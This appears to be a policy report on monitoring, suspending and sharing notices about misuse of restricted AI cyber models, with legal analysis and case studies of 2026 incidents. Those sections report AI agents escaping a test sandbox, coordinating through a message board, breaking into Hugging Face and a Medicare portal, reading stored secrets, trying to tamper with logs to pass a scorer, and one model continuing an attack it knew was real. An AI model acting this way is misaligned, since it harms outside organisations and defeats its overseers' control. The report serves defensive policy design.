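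The update does not give the number of notices, how quickly they arrived or any case in which a notice led to a suspension. The evidence that the channel works comes from its operator and, without these details, is too general to check.

The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. The companies had a strong commercial reason to cooperate on this, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would be as quick to warn each other about a customer who attacks someone else.

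The agreement also excludes developers other than its six members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that develop advanced models, and to build channels to governments where needed. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggested that developers could voluntarily brief agencies on new capabilities or early test results, and called for clearer legal protection for companies that share information.

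### Newer exchanges and government channels

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for threat information about AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). SAFE could reach companies outside the Forum, but the announcement is not evidence that anyone has exchanged a notice through it.

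Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body might agree on a common format for notices, but running an exchange would also require staff on call at night.

Some governments want to share incident reports across borders. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* describes an online meeting in October, hosted by the leaders of Norway and Finland, to follow up an international call for controls on advanced AI. Wong suggested that interested countries start with a pilot for securely sharing incident reports. The pilot would cover near misses, as aviation reporting does, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Neither the US nor the Chinese leader signed the original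 call, which limits what the pilot could achieve because the best-known restricted models come from American companies.

A US rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, likely to take effect in early 2027, will cover most larger companies in 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare and finance. They will have to report substantial cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. But a hospital that reports a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used an AI model, so officials would still need the AI provider's records to link the attack to the model.

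### Whether a notice should suspend access elsewhere

Companies could agree to suspend anyone whom another provider has suspended. This would be fast, but it would also copy every mistake.

Suppose each report is wrong 20% of the time. If two reports are independent, the chance that both are wrong is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

If the second report merely repeats the first, it is wrong whenever the first is, so the chance stays at 20%. More generally, let e be the error rate of an original report and c the chance that the second report is a copy:

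P(both wrong) = e × (c + (1 − c) × e)

With e = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the result is 12%. A provider that assumes second reports are always independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of three.

Companies can easily mistake a repeated warning for independent confirmation. Suppose Provider A warns Provider B about a security firm. B suspends the firm and tells Provider C, which has already heard from A. C now has two notices that both rest on A's evidence. If C suspends the firm too, A may take this as proof that it was right. To prevent this, companies should trace each notice to its original evidence and never count a suspension based on another company's notice as a new report.

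Two providers can also make the same mistake without copying each other. An authorised test that uses both their models may look like an attack to each of them, or a competitor may send both the same false complaint. Two providers would rarely make independent errors about the same honest firm. If both accuse an honest firm, their errors most likely have a common cause, and a reviewer should look for it.

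A company that receives an incident report can usually corroborate it best by searching its own logs. If Provider B finds requests about 198.51.100.7, it has evidence that does not depend on Provider A's monitoring. Finding none does not disprove the report, because the user may never have used B's model for the attack. When customers hold their own content, B may need their help to search it.

A recipient can protect itself during this check by holding the account for a few hours. Suppose providers send 100 notices, each about a different security firm, and 20 of the notices are wrong. Every firm is also a customer of four other providers. If all four suspend automatically for seven days, the honest firms lose:

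20 × 4 × 7 = 560 days of access

They also lose their main model and their backups at the same time. If the four providers instead hold each account for four hours and then clear the honest firms, the loss is:

20 × 4 × 4 = 320 hours, or about 13 days

The automatic hold stops a real attacker just as quickly, provided that someone reviews the case before the four hours are up.

Provider B needs to know the chance that the customer is misusing its own model, which may be much lower than the chance that Provider A's notice is right. If the notice has an 80% chance of being right, and one in ten genuine attackers at A also misuses B's model, the chance of misuse at B is 8%. In the earlier example, suspending one user was worthwhile above 0.4%, and suspending a whole organisation for a week was worthwhile above 9%, so 8% is enough to act against one user but not a whole organisation. A short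 hold is a better first step than a week's suspension because checking B's logs could sharply raise or lower the 8%.

Providers can act more freely on technical indicators than on accusations. Blocking a known malicious script, or using a reported jailbreak to improve a classifier, normally does little harm to honest users. Blocking an internet address is riskier because thousands of people may share it.

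If Provider A discovers a mistake, it has to tell everyone who received the notice, including companies that got it second-hand. This is possible only if each company records where it sent the notice. CISA 2015 similarly requires US federal agencies to have procedures for telling recipients that an indicator was wrong, according to the U.S. Code. Recipients then have to restore access and remove the accusation from their vetting files, or the accused firm could fail its next application because of the same error.

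### Information sharing between banks

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US banks share information with each other about customers suspected of money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, and a bank that registers and follows the rules is protected from liability for sharing (a "safe harbour").

On 12 June 2026, FinCEN widened its guidance on information sharing between banks. Its 2020 fact sheet covered activities that might involve terrorism or money laundering. Under the new fact sheet, suspected fraud is enough, and the bank does not have to identify any laundered money, according to Morrison Foerster. Banks may share information in real time, even if the sender has no reason to think it concerns the recipient's customers. They may exchange alerts from their monitoring systems, including signs that several accounts share identifying details or that logins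 come from distant places. An AI provider would look for much the same signs of a stolen key.

McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) notes that banks may share information about named individuals as well as organisations and countries. The U.S. Treasury strongly encourages them to share it, but the legal protection may be narrower than the guidance suggests. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* reports that Daniel Stipano, a lawyer and former bank regulator, warned that the statute's safe harbour covers money laundering rather than fraud and that no court has tested it. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance. AI companies that want dependable protection would therefore need it written into a statute.

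Banks' experience also shows how such a system can harm people who are wrongly accused. The rules let a bank use shared information when it decides whether to open or keep an account. Customers have long complained that banks close accounts without explanation, and some of those customers have done nothing wrong. They may be unable to correct a false accusation, partly because banks must keep their suspicious activity reports to the government secret, including the fact that a report exists. It is unclear how many of these closures began with a tip from another bank, because the exchanges are confidential.

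AI companies could copy the registration of participants, the limited purpose and the protection for honest reports. They should be able to handle mistakes better because they don't normally have a comparable duty of secrecy. A provider could tell a suspended customer that it acted partly on another company's notice and give the customer a way to challenge it. The provider might have to delay this if the police are investigating or the explanation would help an attacker.

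### Legal duties to report

Reporting laws require developers to inform governments about the most serious incidents but don't require them to warn competitors. New York's deadline is 72 hours, while deadlines in California and the EU depend on the incident's severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
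|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases such a risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests |
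| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, similar to California's list | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act and general-purpose AI code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, by severity | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
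| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, once those rules apply | Providers of the systems | Serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights | At most 15 days, or sooner for deaths and critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | As above |

New York amended the RAISE Act after its governor signed it, so summaries of the original bill may describe different duties.

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. An incident report under the code must include the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports, and give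 users a clear way to report them.

These thresholds exclude most of the incidents that lead to a suspension. The break-in described in the sample notice harmed nobody physically and affected only one server, so it would probably not meet California's threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials said even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below it. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

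GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, and governments to pilot protection for companies that report early and candidly. Near misses would be difficult to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident, but found no agreed definition as of July 2025. If every blocked request counted, a provider of a restricted cyber model could overwhelm regulators with reports about legitimate work. A more practical rule might cover only cases in which a safeguard failed and something else, such as luck, prevented the harm.

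The American part of the table could soon change. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would override. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a revised outline from one of the bill's sponsors on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. At a December panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), a state lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about how far a federal law should override state laws.

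### Competition and privacy law

Lawyers have warned that coordination between the leading AI developers could count as restricting output and so break US competition law, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). This warning mainly concerns plans to slow down development. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for cooperation on safety, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the companies did not need one, as Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported.

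CISA 2015 already exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, according to the U.S. Code. The exemption covers incident notices about a stolen key or an exploit. It would probably not cover a warning about someone who asked for help making a pathogen, because that threat is not to an information system.

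The Act's exemption also does not cover boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. A company that decides for itself how to respond to a notice therefore faces less legal risk than a group whose members have agreed to suspend anyone that one of them names. This is another reason to avoid automatic suspension across companies, especially when the accused firm competes with the provider that sent the notice.

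In the EU, the GDPR applies if a notice identifies a person, and an internet address can be enough to identify someone. A provider can argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing attacks, but it has to show that the sharing is necessary, which is easier for a script's hash than for a suspect's name. The GDPR also restricts processing data about criminal offences, so a shared list of suspected attackers may need specific permission in law. If a company corrects inaccurate data at a person's request, it must normally tell everyone who received the data.

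The GDPR limits decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By analogy, a provider whose notices automatically trigger suspensions elsewhere might be legally responsible for part of that decision. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company that loses access would have to rely mainly on its contract.

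### The status of the US sharing law

CISA 2015 also requires courts to dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator if the company followed the Act, according to the U.S. Code. The Act creates no duty to share an indicator, or to warn anyone or act after receiving one. Its protection for sharing doesn't cover how a company responds to an indicator, so a customer could still sue a provider for wrongly suspending the customer because of a notice.

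Companies might also fear that regulators will use their notices against them. The Act prohibits governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, except when developing cybersecurity rules. The U.S. Code also applies this limit to state and local governments.

These protections may not last. The Act expired in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* gives the same date in describing the temporary funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September.

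The House has passed a longer renewal as Section 1706 of its annual defence bill. The section would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep it in the final bill.

Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants it to include a ban on government pressure to restrict speech on social media, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. The text was not yet public, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026), so it was unclear whether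 Section 1706 would survive.

If the Act lapses again, sharing will remain legal in many cases, but companies will lose its antitrust exemption and its protection from lawsuits. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had seen little change without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. He believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation.

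## How the three safeguards worked together in the incidents of 2026

Four incidents in 2026 left enough public evidence to trace how the safeguards worked, from the first harmful action to the last notice. In April, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government server. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests.

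Only the Mythos case involves outsiders using a restricted model. The other three involve developers' own agents and tests, so they are only partly relevant to use by vetted customers. The agents ran without the safeguards that normally protect public models, and the company could stop the work without interrupting a client. But the companies still needed to keep a log, have someone read it, decide to stop the work and notify the people affected.

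### The delays in each case

| Incident | Start | First detection, and by whom | Access stopped | Affected party told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use Mythos Preview | 7 April (reported) | Unknown | Unknown; reportedly still open on 23 April | Unknown when Anthropic, the affected party, learned of it | By 23 April, in the press |
| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | 19 June | By 12 August, OpenAI | Unknown for the agent; portal offline on 15 September | 10 September | 24 September, Australia's prime minister |
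| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8 July (escape from the test); 11 July (Hugging Face's systems) | Week of 13 July, Hugging Face | 13 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July, Hugging Face; 21 July, OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April (earliest case) | 23 July, Anthropic | Unknown for each breach; all cyber tests stopped on 23 July | 27 July; one organisation not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July, Anthropic |

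The Medicare dates are in Australian time. OpenAI took 83 days from the break-in to tell the Australian government, and Anthropic took at least 88 days in its earliest case. OpenAI told Hugging Face after nine days, but Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself. The Australian agency and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected theirs, so they depended on the developer to read its own logs and tell them.

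### Mythos: access without an attack

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group got in through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the members talked on a private Discord channel and got in on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which also relies on Bloomberg, gives the date as 7 April.

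The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release without attacking anyone. If so, a classifier that looks for exploits and stolen data might have flagged nothing. A simpler check of whether each request came from an approved person could have exposed the group on the first day. That check would have required a log that identified individuals, not just the contractor's environment.

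Therefore, either the alert failed and Anthropic's monitoring missed the group for 16 days, or the suspension failed because Anthropic noticed the group and left its access open. Investigators do sometimes leave access open to identify an intruder. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. This wording suggests, but does not prove, that the company was responding to outside information.

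### Hugging Face: an alert that stopped nothing

OpenAI's technical report on the July attack describes agents taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it first to leave messages for each other and then to reach the internet. They were trying to get the answers to the test, which they had inferred were probably on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

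OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, at least, the log and the alert both worked, but the suspension safeguard failed because people decided not to stop the test.

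However, a stop that day might not have prevented the attack. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, responders discovered that the agents had administrator access. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI had restored the tests too early. The leaders in charge of incident response had not realised how important the message board was, so their repair closed one route to the internet without dealing with agents that were cooperating to find another.

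Hugging Face detected the break-in with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had cancelled the stolen credentials and informed the police, but that it did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about unusual activity on its own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, which an intruder might be able to use to interfere with the next alert. Agents had also found a stolen key left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

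The two companies connected their investigations less than a day after they began comparing technical details. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that OpenAI's server name and the same storage account appeared in its investigation. Hugging Face's public disclosure four days earlier had contained no such indicators, which helps explain why OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in it.

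Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research reported that agents had tried to tamper with logs to make the test's scorer accept cheating. Greenblatt had spent six days at OpenAI with two staff members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the visit. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. This is consistent with the case for keeping a log outside the agent's control, although the evidence comes from the company that kept the log.

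OpenAI has since changed its rule for severe alerts. Staff on call are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, someone had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is easier to make now that the details of the attack are known, and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

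Suspending a model throughout a company was also slow. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of internal models involved, but it found another version running and stopped it on 29 July. To withdraw a model quickly, a provider must be able to list every place where it runs, and this applies to customers' models as well.

### Medicare: a notice in the wrong inbox

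The agent in the Medicare case had the harmless task of researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or kept its access.

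Nobody noticed the break-in when it happened in June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of training and test runs. The company's records were therefore adequate, but no alert had led anyone to them. Australia's own systems also missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

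OpenAI was also slow to give notice, waiting at least another 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. From 2027, New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, although this breach might not have counted as one. Albanese criticised the delay, which is hard to justify. OpenAI had finished enough of its review to document the case, and a short warning would have let the agency close the flaw while the company investigated further.

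OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw it 35 and a half hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day, 88 days after the agent broke in. Until then, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

The agency rated the incident as low in impact, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until 19 September, so Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but these could only help once somebody read the offer. A company that sends an urgent notice needs to reach a person who can act on it, and to call if nobody confirms receipt.

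### Anthropic's tests: logs nobody had read

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs. Across six of them, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

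Anthropic kept detailed transcripts that included the models' reasoning, but the alerting step failed, and for up to three months Anthropic did not discover what was in them. It acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Once it looked at the transcripts, it stopped all cyber tests the same day, identified the three incidents by the next day and contacted the organisations after the weekend.

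The models' own judgement was an unreliable safeguard. Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that it was attacking a real company, but continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was not. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic thought it had already gone too far. As Anthropic says, three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

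An automatic safeguard outside Anthropic shortened one of the attacks. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Removing the package could not cancel credentials the model had already taken, so the company also needed to be notified.

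OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July served as an incident notice for Anthropic because it described a weakness that another developer could look for in its own tests. Anthropic looked for the same kind of failure and found its own breaches. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July described an attack by an unknown party, and it had not led OpenAI to its own agents in the same way.

### A stolen key at an approved firm

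No provider suspended a paying customer in any of these cases, so the following example of how that might work is invented. Example Security is a firm approved for penetration testing. One of its developers leaves an API key in a public file, and a thief copies it. At 14:00 on a Thursday, the thief starts using the key to attack a hospital that has never hired the firm.

The thief sends 40 requests an hour, or one every 90 seconds. As in the earlier example, the account's suspicion score reaches the alert threshold at the fourteenth request, after 21 minutes. An automatic freeze takes another minute, and access tokens that the thief has already obtained keep working for 15 more:

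21 + 1 + 15 = 37 minutes of exposure

If a person has to review the alert before the freeze and takes four hours, the exposure becomes:

21 + 240 + 1 + 15 = 277 minutes

The table adds a third option, which borrows the 30-minute limit that OpenAI set for its internal alerts.

| | Freeze first | Freeze unless cleared in 30 minutes | Four-hour review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 14:21 | 14:21 | 14:21 |
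| Freeze takes effect | 14:22 | 14:52 | 18:22 |
| Last token expires | 14:37 | 15:07 | 18:37 |
| Exposure | 37 minutes | 67 minutes | 277 minutes |
| Requests sent by the thief | 24 | 44 | 184 |

With a four-hour review, the thief can send 170 requests after the monitor raises the alert, compared with 10 if the provider freezes the key before the review. Four hours is a reasonable assumption, since OpenAI needed more than five and a half hours on 19 July to begin stopping its own tests.

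When a person reviews first, the review accounts for 87% of the 277 minutes of exposure, so a better monitor would hardly reduce the total. When software freezes the key, the 21 minutes before the alert are the largest part. The provider could then reduce exposure more by alerting earlier, for instance by checking each target against the authorised scope, than by freezing the key faster.

The thief's speed also matters. An automated agent that sends 400 requests an hour sets off the alert after 2.1 minutes. The total exposure lasts only 18.1 minutes, but the agent can send 120 requests in that time, five times as many as the slower thief, mostly on tokens that stay valid after the freeze. A thief who sends two requests an hour sets off the alert after seven hours, and can send only eight more during a four-hour review. So freezing first is most valuable against fast agents, and a provider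 could reserve it for accounts that are sending requests quickly.

### The firm's review and the warning to others

The provider freezes only the stolen key, so the firm's other testers keep working. In this example the firm stores the content, and the provider knows only that the alert is for high-severity exploit activity. At 14:22 the provider calls the firm's duty number and gives the key's label, the time, the category and the severity.

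The employee on duty opens the 14 requests in the firm's own storage. She finds that they came from an unfamiliar network, that the developer who owns the key was in a meeting, and that no client has given permission to test the target. At 14:50 she tells the provider that somebody has stolen the key. The firm cancels the key and searches the public file for other credentials. It also reads all 24 of the thief's requests, including those that arrived after the alert, because the thief may have got something useful from the later answers.

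The hospital needs a warning as soon as possible. The firm knows the target but may be embarrassed to admit that its key was involved, and the provider does not know which hospital to warn. Before restoring access, the provider can require the firm to reveal the target's address and confirm that it has reached someone at the hospital. If the firm instead emailed a general inbox at 14:50 and staff took as long to read the message as Services Australia did, they would see the warning at 02:20 on Saturday.

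At 15:20 the provider sends other AI companies a notice containing the hospital's address, the address of the thief's network and a hash of the thief's script. It leaves out the firm's name because the firm is a victim. Provider B searches its own logs and finds requests from the same network that used a different security firm's key. This is new evidence of a second theft, so B can freeze that key without relying on the first provider's judgement. Provider C finds nothing and takes no action against its customers.

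The investigation may itself set off alerts, as Hugging Face's responders found in July. They ended up analysing more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on the company's own machines. If Example Security pastes the thief's commands into a model from the provider that has just frozen its key, a monitor might flag them as a continuation of the attack. The firm should agree with the provider in advance on a separate project for this work.

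### Returning the key

At 17:00, the firm asks for its access back. By then it has issued a new key that works only from its own network, and the provider has removed the thief's requests from the account's suspicion score. The provider restores ordinary analysis straight away but keeps tool use switched off for that project until Friday morning.

The firm uses the evening to check whether the thief obtained anything that still works, such as a client's login that an agent had saved. OpenAI's experience shows why this is necessary. Its responders began stopping the tests on 19 July partly because agents had found a signing key that others had stolen six days earlier.

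On Friday the provider updates the other companies. It confirms the theft, says that the original key no longer works and gives a date after which they should stop searching for the network address. It can also tell Example Security that another firm lost a key to the same thief, without naming that firm, so that both firms look for a common source.

### The same alert without a thief

Suppose instead that the key was not stolen and a tester is using it from a client's office, which explains the unfamiliar network. The client added a server last week and signed an amended permission, but nobody entered the amendment in the provider's system. The tester's agent checks the server for one flaw in 14 slightly different ways, and the monitor wrongly counts these as 14 separate pieces of evidence. The provider freezes the key at 14:22, as it did before.

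The employee on duty finds the amendment and sends it and the server's address to the provider at 14:40. The provider confirms the permission with the client and restores access at 15:00. The tester has lost 38 minutes and has to check what state the agent left the server in. If a person had reviewed the alert first, the tester would probably have lost nothing.

This delay looks small for one tester but adds up as false alerts increase. In the earlier example of a restricted model with 9 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, honest users would lose about 3,170 hours if accounts were frozen before review. Attackers would lose the 36 hours they would have had if each true alert had waited for a four-hour review. If a scope check reduced the false alerts to about 100, honest users would lose only about 63 hours. An hour of attack can do far more harm than an hour of delay, so freezing first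 is easy to defend with the scope check but not without it. Automatic freezing therefore depends on customers keeping their declared scope up to date, which this firm failed to do.

The provider also has to answer quickly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule mostly delays the company's own experiments, so OpenAI has a reason to resolve false alarms. When a provider freezes a customer's key, a false alarm disrupts the customer's work instead. If the alert came at 14:21 on a Saturday and nobody at the provider could read the amendment until 9:00 on Monday, the firm would wait almost 43 hours.

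In this version, the provider benefits from waiting for the firm's answer before warning other companies. If it had sent a notice at 14:25, those companies would have searched their logs for the client's new server, found the same tester's work and perhaps frozen the firm's backup model as well. Waiting does little harm if the customer replies within half an hour. If no reply comes, the provider can send the technical indicators alone, marked as unconfirmed.
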